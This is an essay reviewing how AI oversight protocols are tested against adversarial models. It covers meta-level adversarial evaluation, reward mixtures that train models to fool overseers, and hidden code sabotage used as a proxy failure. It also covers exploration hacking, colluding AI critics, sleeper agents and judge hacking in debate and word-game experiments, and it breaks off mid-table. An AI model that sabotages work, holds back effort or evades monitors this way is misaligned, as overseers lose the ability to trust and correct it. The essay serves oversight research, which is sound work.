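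Averaging over questions hides another kind of failure. A judge who was certain of the truth on 81 questions out of 100 and certain of the falsehood on the other 19 would have an average ASD of 1.24, the same as the unaided judge's in the experiment. On those 19 questions, however, the ASD would be −2, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to give the wrong answer.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose that future work also look at the worst-case ASD, because a very capable model might do serious harm with a single action, such as writing one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the overseer. A good average would therefore give little assurance that a protocol is safe. They haven't tested the idea, and using the minimum ASD would be awkward. A protocol would score −2 whether the judge was completely fooled on one question or nineteen, and one wrong entry in the answer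 key could produce the same score. The share of questions with a negative ASD would be a steadier figure to report alongside the minimum. Both figures would still cover only the questions the experimenter included, and a model looking for weaknesses may find much worse cases.

Even a protocol with a positive ASD on every question might fail to make a model honest, because the model has to learn from the incentive. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models in a form of debate whose rewards, in theory, favour honesty. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Instead of becoming truthful, the models settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. This is weak evidence about larger models with longer training, since these models had only about a billion parameters and the one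 making the claims received at most 20 updates. But it does show that finding a favourable incentive is separate from finding that a model is honest, and ASD can establish only the first.

Like accuracy, ASD depends on an answer key. *Synthetic scalable oversight* warns that a protocol that rewards honesty on small problems might stop doing so on problems beyond human ability. It proposes generating artificial networks of claims and arguments, of any size and with known truth values, and training tiny agents in them to see whether a protocol that works on small networks fails on large ones. The hard part is making the networks resemble real arguments. So far the researchers have built them only for mathematics, and they have not tested whether agents trained in them can guide real language models.

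## The case for assuming the model is an adversary

The third view is that an oversight benchmark needs a serious adversary, meaning the most harmful model that experimenters can train without the overseer noticing anything wrong. A model that defends a false answer because the experimenter told it to is a fairly mild one. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, set out this idea in 2023, and much of their later work on AI control grew out of it.

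In meta-level adversarial evaluation, a red team looks for models that make an oversight process fail. Most adversarial testing in AI is instead a search for inputs that make a model fail, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules. If the red team can train a model that earns good marks from the overseer while doing serious harm, then good marks from that overseer don't show that a model is safe.

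### What counts as a failure

The test measures what Shlegeris and Greenblatt call local adequacy. An oversight process is locally adequate for a particular model in a particular use if it can detect when one of the model's actions would be harmful, at least in cases where the model itself can. That last condition excludes honest mistakes. Whoever wrote the tree program apparently didn't know that its lower limit was wrong, so a judge could approve the program and still be locally adequate. Ordinary benchmarks therefore cover errors that this test leaves out.

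"Local" means a result holds for one model and one use. A process might be adequate for writing advice but not for server code, so Shlegeris and Greenblatt would test the two separately. They would also use the model that the developers intend to deploy, so that nobody has to guess whether results from a weaker model apply to it.

The main example is a model that writes code for the data centre it runs in and might hide security flaws in that code. Nobody can directly count the flaws that every reviewer misses, because nobody knows about them. The experimenters therefore need a proxy failure, which is a bad action that is as hard to get past the overseer as the real one but that they can observe. For example, they could challenge the red team to train a model whose code passes review and then deletes a particular file on a server that the model has no permission to use. To delete the file,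 the model first has to gain control of the server, which is also the difficult part of doing real damage there. The proxy is good if a model could get away with deleting the file exactly when it could get away with the real sabotage.

### Training the adversary

When the experimenters have both the overseer's verdict and a better-informed expert's, the red team can train its model on a mixture of the two:

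$$R = \alpha R_{\text{oversight}} - (1-\alpha) R_{\text{true}}$$

Here $R_{\text{oversight}}$ is the reward from the overseer, $R_{\text{true}}$ is the reward from the expert, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the model simply tries to please the overseer, as in ordinary sandwiching. Lower values also pay it for doing badly in the expert's eyes. Some invented numbers show what happens to a model choosing between three answers:

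| Answer | Overseer's reward | Expert's reward | $R$ at $\alpha = 1$ | $R$ at $\alpha = 0.9$ | $R$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 1.00 | **0.90** | 0.71 | −0.81 |
| Subtly bad | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | **0.76** | −0.01 |
| Plainly bad | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.18 | **0.02** |

The overseer slightly prefers the good answer to the subtly bad one, so a model trained only on the overseer's reward learns to give the good one. Adding a small reward for harm is enough to make the model give the subtly bad answer instead. A large reward for harm outweighs the overseer's reward, so the model gives an answer that any overseer would reject, which is useless to the red team.

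The red team's model therefore has to look normal. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggest two conditions as an example. The model's average reward from the overseer must beat the tenth percentile of rewards from ordinary training, and no single action may earn much less than the lowest reward seen in ordinary training. Without the second condition, the model could make up for one blatant act with many good ones. The worst model that meets both conditions shows how much harm a model can do while its rewards still look normal.

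Few researchers have tried this. One exception is *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, which trains models with adversarial incentives of different strengths in a word game.

### Four ways to obtain ground truth

The simplest way to find out whether an output is bad is to spend more on checking it than the developers could afford during training. If the usual overseer is a contractor with a few minutes per item, the experimenters can pay specialists to study a sample for much longer. An output counts as a failure if it looks fine to the contractor but terrible to the specialists.

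Changing the setting so that the bad outcome is visible, as with the deleted file, removes the need for specialists. This works better for flagrant actions than for unhelpful ones, because when a model gives worse research advice than it could have, the outcome isn't visible in this way.

When overseers couldn't recognise bad advice, experimenters can test oversight in a field where they know more than the overseer does. Suppose a model will help mathematicians in a new subfield, and the mathematicians worry about bad advice they couldn't recognise. The experimenters recruit mathematicians who know as little about number theory as the real overseers know about the new subfield. The red team then trains a model to give number-theory advice that looks good to these recruits but bad to number theorists. Forecasting allows a cheaper version, in which the overseer judges predictions about a past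 political crisis using only what people knew before some date, and the experimenters score the predictions against what happened. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh Radhakrishnan argues that fields with reliable experts need not be easier than fields without them. He suggests that designing secure cryptography may be about as hard as AI safety research, and that people may be better at judging cryptography because they have worked on it for longer.

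The experimenters can even run this test without knowing the right answer. They train two copies of the model, each to satisfy the overseer, and reward the pair for contradicting each other on something important. If both copies score well while contradicting each other, the overseer has accepted at least one bad answer. This partly avoids the dependence on an answer key that limits metrics such as judge accuracy and ASD. But if the red team can't produce such a contradiction, that doesn't show the overseer is adequate, because it may be forcing both copies into the same mistake.

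Each of these methods relies on the experimenters knowing roughly how a model might deceive them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think that coming up with a deception is much easier than carrying it out, so people should be able to anticipate the deceptions of models somewhat smarter than themselves. They expect this to stop being true eventually.

### Two scores for one protocol

According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, the weakness of sandwiching is that a model could earn the same reward by answering well everywhere or by answering well only where it knows the developers can check. Sandwiching experiments take place where the developers can check, so both kinds of model do equally well in them. The adversarial test pushes the model to misbehave in those same places, where the experimenters can see how much the overseer misses. They don't have to hide the test from the model, because they want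 to know what it *can* get past the overseer, whatever it would normally choose to do.

Fabien Roger's *Protocol evaluations* shows that a scheming model could make even a very good sandwiching experiment misleading. Suppose that developers want a model's help with alignment research. To test their protocol, they remove string theory from the training data. They then apply the whole protocol to string theory, with supervisors who know no more about it than the best alignment researchers know about alignment, and check the model's work against the withheld physics. If the protocol works in several fields like this, it should work for alignment research, unless something makes the model behave differently there. A scheming model has a reason to behave differently, because doing honest work in physics doesn't set back its goals and may persuade the developers to trust a bad protocol.

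Roger's formula therefore keeps the scheming and non-scheming cases apart, and the distinction can change which protocol a developer should choose. Suppose that protocol X scores 0.90 with a cooperative model and 0.20 with an adversary, while Y scores 0.80 and 0.60. If the probability of an adversary is $p$, the expected scores are

$$E[X] = 0.90(1-p) + 0.20p = 0.90 - 0.70p$$

$$E[Y] = 0.80(1-p) + 0.60p = 0.80 - 0.20p$$

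X and Y are equal at $p = 0.2$, where both come to 0.76. X is the better choice below that probability, and Y is better above it. A benchmark that tested only cooperative models would rank X first regardless of the probability.

More generally, let $a$ be X's lead with a cooperative model and $b$ be Y's lead with an adversary. Y is the better choice once

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.10 and $b$ is 0.40. The calculation makes sense only if the scores measure what the developer cares about, and judge accuracy usually doesn't. An adversary's successful sabotage may do far more harm than a cooperative model's approved mistake. If each point of Y's lead against an adversary mattered ten times as much, $b$ would be 4 and the threshold would fall to about 2.4%. A developer who thought scheming quite unlikely would still have reason to prefer Y.

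Roger suggests making a very rough guess at $p$, based on the kinds of behaviour training tends to produce and on experiments with models too weak to scheme. He also doubts that multiplying everything out is always the best way to decide, and suggests it may be better to think about the three quantities separately. That seems sensible given how uncertain $p$ is, and it requires benchmarks to publish the two scores separately.

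### Training signals and fixed models

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for grant proposals in technical AI safety, describes control evaluations as a conservative way to assess AI debate, AI critics and other oversight methods. In the online discussion of the call, a researcher who works on debate objected that this description gets the purpose of oversight wrong.

A control evaluation replaces a model that the developers don't trust with a hostile one, usually after training is over. The objection is that scalable oversight is supposed to *produce* a trustworthy model by giving it better rewards during training, so an evaluation that substitutes a hostile model never examines the one that oversight produced. The researcher added that the theory behind debate depends on how debaters argue at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing its strategy, and that only training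 gets them there. Many recent oversight experiments involve no training, so part of the same objection applies to them.

The researcher did accept a different experiment, in which the red team supplies a hostile model and the blue team trains it under the protocol to see whether it improves. *Protocol evaluations* calls this a "malign initialization". The best-known example is the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to behave harmlessly when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. They then trained it on harmless behaviour using only 2023 prompts. When they changed the year to 2024, the model still behaved harmfully.

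This tests training directly, but the result depends on whether a flaw the red team planted responds to training as a natural one would. In an extreme case Roger gives, the blue team could erase the model's weights and retrain it from scratch by the developers' usual method. This would remove everything the red team had done, so the blue team would get a perfect score. But if the developers feared that their usual method produces scheming models, repeating it would not help them. A limit on computing power would rule out full retraining, but any technique that disturbs the weights a little could get some of the same undeserved credit.

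He prefers the workaround described earlier, in which the red team has to match the real model's training performance with a hostile model that gets no further training. Because the hostile model's weights never change, the blue team gets no credit for accidentally erasing the red team's work.

If a good enough red team can't match that performance without making its model harmless, any model that training might have produced with the same record should be harmless too. A bad result is harder to interpret, because it shows that the training data allow a harmful model, but training might still reliably produce a harmless one. The researcher's objection is strong here, since a protocol could fail this test and still work.

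Exploration hacking can also undermine a good result. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying its best behaviour during training, so training cannot reward it. Suppose that debaters trained on string theory earn an average reward of 0.9 from the judge, and that no hostile debater can reach 0.9 while misleading the judge, so the protocol passes. The developers then train debaters on alignment research, where a scheming model never tries its most convincing correct arguments, and the reward levels off at 0.7. The developers don't know that 0.9 was possible. A misleading debater may reach 0.7 easily, which the string theory result did not rule out.

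Roger thinks a test could account for exploration hacking but has no precise proposal, so he falls back on malign initializations where it is a concern. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would make exploration hacking harder by mixing reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate AI-assisted people. A model could then safely hold back only if it was very confident about which kind of training it was in.

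A scheming model might also resist the red team's training, leaving weaknesses in the overseer unexploited so that the blue team wouldn't fix them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt take this seriously but expect to overcome it in most important settings, except when successful misbehaviour is so rare that training has almost nothing to reward. They note that experimenters sometimes only need to *estimate* how well the model would do if it tried, which is easier than making it try. Their expectation is a judgement about future models, and they don't fully argue for it.

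### Whether the test is too pessimistic

Roger himself calls adversarial tests pessimistic because they assume the model is scheming, and he thinks it is far from certain that early transformative AI systems will scheme. A developer who rejected every protocol that failed such a test might give up a useful one to guard against scheming when its model isn't a schemer.

Some uses of oversight also tolerate occasional failures. Radhakrishnan has described debate as mainly a protocol for low-stakes alignment, where average performance is what matters. If a judge rewards one bad program in a thousand, the only effect is a slightly worse training signal. An evaluation in which an adversary finds that program would give a misleading picture of the protocol.

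This reply is convincing for work where mistakes can be corrected, but much less so where a single action could do lasting damage. Shlegeris and Greenblatt point out that most plans for preventing sudden catastrophes involve a slow, reliable process that can recognise any catastrophic action the model is able to take, and a faster monitor that learns from it. Good average performance isn't enough for that. Ordinary tests are also bad at finding such failures, whereas a red team produces them directly. If a model takes a disastrous action once in a million tasks, experimenters may have to run an ordinary test for longer than the deployment itself to see it. They can save time by giving the model more tasks in which it could do serious harm, but then the test looks less like normal use.

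Assuming the model is an adversary is harder to defend when a technique works by influencing how the model generalises. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, and researchers try to get it to learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Some of these techniques rely on analysing the model's internals. Radhakrishnan notes that a red team can challenge such a technique only if it can shape those internals, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do to the same extent. The test will therefore make the technique look weaker than it is. A commenter on his post expected that *no* weak-to-strong technique could do well in an adversarial test, while some oversight protocols could, and saw this as a reason to rely more on oversight.

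But the test partly guarantees that outcome, because a technique that improves generalisation can't get any credit if the red team decides how the model generalises. Shlegeris and Greenblatt accept that some interventions might make models more inclined to behave well without improving the overseer, and that sandwiching would register this benefit while an adversarial test would not. In 2023 they knew of no such intervention that seemed very useful, but they expected that some might appear.

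They therefore recommend running both kinds of test, and so do Roger and Radhakrishnan. A commenter on *Protocol evaluations* who takes scheming seriously still attributed about half of the existential risk from misaligned AI to other failures, and considered those failures easier to study. On this view, a benchmark that used only adversaries would leave out a large part of what developers need to know.

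### When the overseers are AI systems

Everything so far assumes one hostile model and an overseer that the experimenters can trust, but in debate a second model is part of the oversight. If both models are copies of the same scheming system, the critic may deliberately approve the author's bad work. The critic of the tree program also approved bad work, without being told to, and a colluding critic's speeches might look much the same.

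To test for collusion, the red team has to control all the untrusted models at once, and it is unclear what should count as a win in that case. The rule is fairly simple for a single model. The blue team runs its training many times and finds a reward that 99% of the trained models exceed. The red team wins if it can produce a bad model with an average reward above that level, using no more training resources than the blue team.

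In debate, a model's reward depends on what the other models do. Shlegeris and Greenblatt tried replacing the reward level with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own. The blue team would claim that its training almost always ends close to an equilibrium, and the red team would look for a harmful set of models equally close to one. They ran into three difficulties:

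- The models may share weights, so one can't change its strategy while the others stay the same.
- If researchers freeze all the models but one and keep training that one, it will probably learn to exploit the others. The models were then never at an equilibrium to begin with.
- Both teams have limited computing power, and the theory of games between players with such limits isn't well enough developed to settle what counts as an equilibrium.

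Each formal rule they came up with had a counterexample, though they thought the counterexamples were unrealistic. They had spent only a couple of person-days on the problem. They provisionally proposed letting people use common sense to decide whether the red team had found a real failure.

That may be good enough for a developer examining its own system, where the same people can review every disputed case. It is less suitable for a public benchmark, because two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same protocol. Until someone finds a better rule, benchmark designers could specify which models are hostile and keep the rest fixed, such as a hostile author with an ordinary critic and judge. The red team's result would then be easy to score, but the designers would have to report collusion between author and critic as an untested risk.

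Researchers also disagree about how easily a model can exploit an AI overseer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that exploitation is more likely when the overseer directly supplies the reward the main model is trying to maximise. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are less worried about one common case, the reward model. This is a network that learns to predict the overseer's verdicts, so that developers don't need a verdict on every output. They expect the reward model to have flaws, but think developers can stop the main model from exploiting them too far by continually updating the reward model with verdicts on the main model's latest outputs. They would therefore test the whole oversight process, including people and any AI assistance, rather than the reward model alone.

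Updating the reward model only helps if the new verdicts are right. When people can recognise a trick once they see it, their corrections will train the reward model to reject it. When people can't judge the work unaided, the corrections have to come from the assisted process, and a trick that fools that process will keep being rewarded no matter how often the developers update the model.

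## Whether an adversary changes which protocol looks best

An adversarial test takes much more work than an ordinary one, because someone has to build the adversary and check what it gets past the protocol. If the same protocol ranked first with or without an adversary, a developer who only wanted to choose between protocols could skip the adversarial test. A developer deciding whether *any* protocol is safe enough would still need it. Few experiments have run several protocols on one task both with and without an adversary. The clearest is *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, the 2025 word-game study mentioned earlier.

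### Three protocols for one word game

The experiment uses a one-move version of the party game CodeNames. The board has six good words and four bad ones. The clue-giver, the model in training, names one clue. A fixed program then guesses words from the board, from most to least similar to the clue, and stops when it hits a bad word. The true score is the number of good words guessed before then.

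The overseer is also a program, and all it can do is ask which of two words is closer to the clue. It uses the answers to judge how good the clue is, and its judgement sets the clue-giver's reward. Because the overseer is a program, the researchers could give it exact flaws:

- A lazy overseer skips two of the six good words, so it sometimes scores a clue too low.
- A negligent overseer ignores two of the four bad words, so it sometimes scores a clue too high.
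- A biased overseer looks at every word but halves the similarity of two bad ones, which works out much like ignoring them.

In an invented example, the clue is "orchard" and the closest words on the board are, in order, apple, tree, *basket*, pear, farm and *bank*, with the bad words in italics. The guesser takes apple and tree and then picks basket, so the true score is 2. An overseer that ignores basket predicts a score of 4.

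Under the basic protocol, the overseer reports its estimate. Under consultancy, the clue-giver also lists the words it expects the guesser to get, and the overseer accepts or rejects the list. The overseer no longer has to go through the good words itself, so laziness does no harm. A negligent overseer would still accept "apple, tree, pear, farm".

The critiques protocol, which the researchers compare to a one-turn debate, adds a second model that raises objections such as "basket comes before pear". The overseer only has to decide whether at least one objection is right. This makes up for negligence, because the critic points to the word that the overseer would have missed. None of the protocols makes up for bias, because a biased overseer gets the comparison between basket and pear wrong and so may dismiss a valid objection.

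To create an adversary, the researchers added an incentive to the clue-giver's reward:

$$R = R_o + s\,(R_o - R_r)$$

$R_o$ is the reward from the flawed overseer, $R_r$ is the reward a flawless overseer would have given, and $s$ is the strength of the incentive. In the example, the negligent overseer gives 4 to a clue that deserves 2. With $s = 0.75$, the clue-giver receives $4 + 0.75 \times 2 = 5.5$ for that clue, but only 4 for a clue that deserves 4. Without the incentive, the clue-giver would receive 4 for either clue and have no reason to prefer one over the other.

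At that strength, the formula is $1.75R_o - 0.75R_r$. Apart from its scale, this is the mixture that Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed, with 70% of the weight on pleasing the overseer. The scale mattered, because the researchers had tried a version that changed the reward even when the two overseers agreed, and it made training worse even with a flawless overseer.

Each clue-giver was a copy of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The researchers first fine-tuned it on random clues in the right format, so it would not start out favouring any overseer or protocol. They then trained it with reinforcement learning and tested it on 4,096 random boards.

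### What the incentive did to the ranking

The table gives the true score after training without the incentive, then with it at a strength of 0.75.

| Overseer | Basic | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

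With a negligent overseer and no incentive, the basic protocol scores slightly higher than consultancy. With the incentive, the basic protocol's true score falls to 1.73, while the average score the overseer reports drops only from 4.22 to 4.00. Consultancy loses much less and ends up well ahead. A developer comparing the two protocols by ordinary training would have chosen the one that an adversary damages more.

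The order also changes with the other two flawed overseers. When the overseer is biased, critiques go from last place to first, by a small margin. When it is lazy, the basic protocol drops from second place to last. With a flawless overseer, the order stays the same, with the basic protocol first.

These results concern the true score, but the researchers also recorded how often the overseer was right, and by that measure the incentive barely changes the ranking. With a negligent overseer and no incentive, accuracy was 43% for the basic protocol, 71% for consultancy and 91% for critiques. With the incentive, it was 25%, 67% and 91%. The comparison is a little unfair to the basic protocol, because its overseer apparently had to get an exact number right while the others only had to say yes or no. Even so, the overseer's verdicts had already revealed the basic protocol's weakness under ordinary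 training, and adding the incentive showed how much damage that weakness could do.

Overseer accuracy can also mislead. When the overseer was lazy, the incentive raised its accuracy under the basic protocol from 49% to 66% while the true score fell from 3.06 to 2.71, so a benchmark that reported only overseer accuracy would have shown an improvement. The incentive penalised clues that were better than the overseer realised, so the clue-giver's clues got worse until they matched the overseer's low estimates.

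### An adversary that searches

The researchers also tried a best-of-N search as the adversary, which draws N possible clues at random, works out the best targets and critiques for each, and plays the clue that earns the highest reward. They ran the search at several strengths, and the results below come from the strength whose true scores were closest, on average, to those of the trained models.

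Against this adversary, consultancy's advantage disappeared. With a negligent overseer, the incentive lowered the basic protocol's score from 2.16 to 1.12 and consultancy's from 2.16 to 1.09, while critiques stayed at 3.07. With a biased overseer, all three protocols ended up between 1.13 and 1.16, so critiques offered no protection.

The researchers are not sure why the search responded so much more strongly to the incentive. They suspect it could exploit random quirks in the similarity scores, which would explain the lower scores in general. But consultancy probably lost its lead because the search always finds a list of targets that the overseer will accept. This makes consultancy almost the same game as the basic protocol. A trained model has to learn to write such lists, and Llama 2 7B may not have learned to do it well. If so, consultancy was robust partly because the clue-giver lacked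 skill, and it would be less robust with a better model.

A ranking of protocols against one adversary may not hold against another. In the word game, a better exploiter closed the gap between two protocols, but in some experiments with language models, a stronger arguer widened it. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a FAR.AI talk, describes work in which stronger debaters made judges more accurate under debate but less accurate under consultancy. The judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look especially bad. A follow-up with a better-calibrated judge still found that debate was the only protocol to improve significantly as the debater got stronger.

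The strength of the incentive also matters. With a milder form of negligence, in which the overseer ignored only one bad word, an incentive strength of 0.375 cut the basic protocol's true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's estimate by only 0.05. Consultancy showed a visible effect only with the stronger flaw and twice that incentive, and even then its true score fell by only about 0.3. A test at one low setting could have missed consultancy's weakness.

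### How far to trust the word game

The critiques protocol was guaranteed to succeed against negligence because it never requires the overseer to search the bad words. The researchers confirmed that the training runs with negligent and flawless overseers were identical. Real reviewers are unlikely to have flaws that a protocol either removes completely or leaves untouched.

Each figure also seems to come from a single training run. With 4,096 boards, the score of any one trained model is precise, but a second run might have produced a somewhat different model. The basic protocol's initial lead of 0.08 over consultancy could easily be chance, but its later deficit of 0.62 is much harder to explain that way. The cautious reading is that the incentive turned a near tie into a clear win for consultancy.

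Unequal training is a more serious problem. The researchers gave the basic protocol 336 training steps and the other two 672, and the protocols also required different amounts of overseer work. The clue-giver still learned fastest under the basic protocol, where with a flawless overseer it reached a score of 2.7 in about 50 steps, compared with about 200 for consultancy and 300 for critiques. None of the runs seemed to have fully converged. When a protocol did not cover the overseer's flaw, the true score under the incentive rose and then began to fall, so a clue-giver that learns slowly may just have had less time to turn against its overseer. The researchers accept that longer runs might have shown larger effects for consultancy and critiques.

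A reader of the study pointed out that the game also rules out misleading critiques. A critic in a real debate can raise a persuasive objection to a correct answer, but in CodeNames the best possible objection always names the bad word that would end the guessing, so a critic can't mislead the overseer by being too convincing. The reader thought this helped explain why the incentive had so little effect on critiques. One of the researchers replied that the biased overseer might make up for the lack of misleading critiques, since it can misjudge how similar a bad word is to the clue. But its bias only makes bad words seem less threatening, so it would lead the overseer to dismiss good objections and never to accept bad ones.

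### Pressure from ordinary training

Misleading critics are a problem in practice when the judge is a language model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve hard maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. Under debate, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. In early runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers had to impose limits of up to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, debate training leads to exploiting the judge by default.

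With the limits in place, debate did better than the baseline, although nobody had deliberately rewarded the solver for cheating. In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. Under debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% for debate and 72.6% for the baseline. (A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%.) The protocols therefore look similar if each is stopped at its peak, but different later on. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop, so the later comparison is more useful.

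*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that ordinary reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge maths answers, and that the successful exploits were "ordinary wrong solutions". For a developer worried about this kind of failure, longer ordinary training may reveal the differences between protocols without any adversarial incentive.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also added an adversary, by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the usual peak under each protocol, and debate still beat the baseline. This is the only direct case in which adding an adversary didn't change the ranking, but it is weak evidence that adversaries don't matter, because training on the reward led the solver to ignore its instructions. The researchers call it a "relatively mild stress test". In the word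 game, the adversarial incentive was part of the reward, so further training made the clue-giver more hostile.

Changing the judge had a bigger effect on the ranking. The researchers tried a longer debate in which the solver could reply to the critic. With the usual judge, the reply brought no advantage. But when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the longer debate worked best, followed by the shorter debate and then the baseline. Anyone comparing protocols under an adversary should therefore keep the judge the same, because the effect of a different judge could be mistaken for an effect of the adversary.

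### Why four different games don't give a ranking

Another way to introduce an adversary is to make oversight a contest. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) sets language models against each other in four games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent. It then estimates how often a guard would succeed against a much more capable opponent.

They measured skill with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

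$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games. In each game, every model got one rating as a guard and another as an opponent. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game, then used the lines to estimate how often guards would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in *general* ability. The estimates allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still.

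| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as one of five villagers, which player is the secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Notice that a program contains a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate can't be compared directly with those of the other protocols, because their chance baselines differ. Elasky and colleagues report that debate has the highest success rate "among the protocols tested", but a judge who tossed a coin would win half of all debates, whereas players who act at random almost never win the other games. If the debate figure of 51.7% comes from a single step of oversight, it is barely better than guessing.

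Correcting for guesswork still wouldn't produce a ranking, because the guards have different jobs. Catching a liar in a party game may be harder or easier than auditing code, whatever protocol the guard uses. To learn whether debate is a better protocol than a plain audit, someone would have to use both on the same programs, with the same guard and opponent. The CodeNames study compared its three protocols this way, so its results are better evidence about rankings, even though the game is much simpler. Engels and colleagues wanted to know how oversight changes as models become more capable, not to rank protocols.

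The estimates also go well beyond the data, since the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points. Extrapolating this far is risky in the code game, where even the strongest opponents won little more than half of the actual games against the weakest guards. Stronger opponents did better only because more of their flawed programs worked as intended. Once a program worked, a stronger opponent was no more likely to get it past the guard. This source of improvement has to run out when nearly all the programs work, but the 400-point estimate depends on it continuing.

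### What a prompted adversary leaves unclear

In two of the four games, debate and wargames, more capable models were no better as opponents. This is expected in debate, since a better model improves the arguments on both sides. The wargames result is harder to interpret. The researchers changed the rules to try to give stronger models an advantage, without much success. They suggest that the models may have done equally well because they all used similar strategies.

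The game may leave little room for skill, but the models may also not have used all of theirs. The researchers created their opponents by prompting alone, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the wargame so often that they left it out. Outright refusals are easy to spot and exclude, but when a model agrees to play and makes only a half-hearted attempt to escape, the guard is credited with a win it did not earn. A flat rating could therefore mean that oversight holds up against stronger models, or that stronger models are less willing to play the adversary.

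Engels and colleagues name prompting as a limitation and say that training models to be hostile would be more realistic. They couldn't do this for every model, because many were proprietary and couldn't be trained that way.

### What to report about the adversary

A benchmark that uses an adversary needs to describe it in enough detail for another laboratory to build a similar one. A label such as "strong" or "adversarial" isn't enough, because the results above depended on several separate choices.

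One is the adversary's goal. The CodeNames incentive paid the clue-giver for causing a *disagreement* between the flawed overseer and a flawless one. The reader who raised the point about critiques suggested a different reward, for a model that deliberately does poor work:

$$-R_r + \lambda \min(0,\; R_o - \bar{R}_o)$$

Here $\bar{R}_o$ is the lowest overseer reward that would still look acceptable, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for falling below it. Above that level, the model gains only by making its work worse. The reader expected a consultant with this goal to exploit the lazy overseer, which a consultant with the original incentive could not do. That would change a cell in the results table where consultancy now looks perfectly safe. Where a benchmark uses a proxy failure, such as deleting a particular file, the goal should include exactly what counts as success.

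A benchmark should also say what the adversary knew, including whether it could see the judge's instructions, test arguments on the judge beforehand, or learn from the correct answers. The best-of-N search could compute how the overseer would respond to every clue before choosing one. The trained clue-giver had to learn this from its rewards, although those rewards also contained information from the flawless overseer.

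Experimenters should first report whether they prompted the adversary, fine-tuned it or trained it with reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the full training curve is more informative than the final score. If the true score was still falling when training stopped, the adversary had probably not reached its full strength. Several independent runs would show whether a small difference between protocols is due to chance.

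The number of attempts can change the result as much as the adversary's skill. Suppose that an adversary writes 50 solutions and one of them is unusually convincing. If it submits a solution at random, it picks that one 2% of the time. If it draws $n$ times from the 50, with repeats allowed, and submits the most convincing solution it drew, the chance becomes

$$1 - \left(\frac{49}{50}\right)^n$$

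which is about 18% for ten draws and 33% for twenty. The effect also depends on the task. The same kind of selection that made coding answers worse in Arcadia Alignment's experiment raised accuracy on a set of visual puzzles by about 20 points. The number of draws is easy to report and reproduce, but it doesn't translate directly into training steps. Selection treats every question separately, while reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on all of them.

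Experimenters could also run the adversary against an overseer with a known weakness before testing any protocol. In the word game, they could use the basic protocol with a negligent overseer. If the adversary can't beat even that overseer, its failure against another protocol wouldn't show that the other protocol is safe.

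## What must be held equal when protocols are compared

Besides the number of attempts an adversary gets, oversight protocols differ in how many model calls they make, how long the judge works on each verdict and what the judge gets to see. If debate uses twice as many calls as consultancy and wins, the extra calls may be the whole reason. Having the judge check each answer twice might have produced the same gain.

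Research on multi-agent discussion illustrates the problem. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote settles the result. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this on seven benchmarks with five copies of each of two small models. On average, a single copy answered 67.0% of questions correctly, and five copies scored 71.5% after two rounds of discussion. But a vote over the five initial answers scored 74.7%. The gain over a single copy therefore came from taking a vote over five answers, and discussion reduced that gain.

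### Six budgets

| Budget | What it limits | How an unequal budget can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Judge effort | Checks, comparisons or words of reasoning per verdict | A judge who checks more will catch more errors under any protocol |
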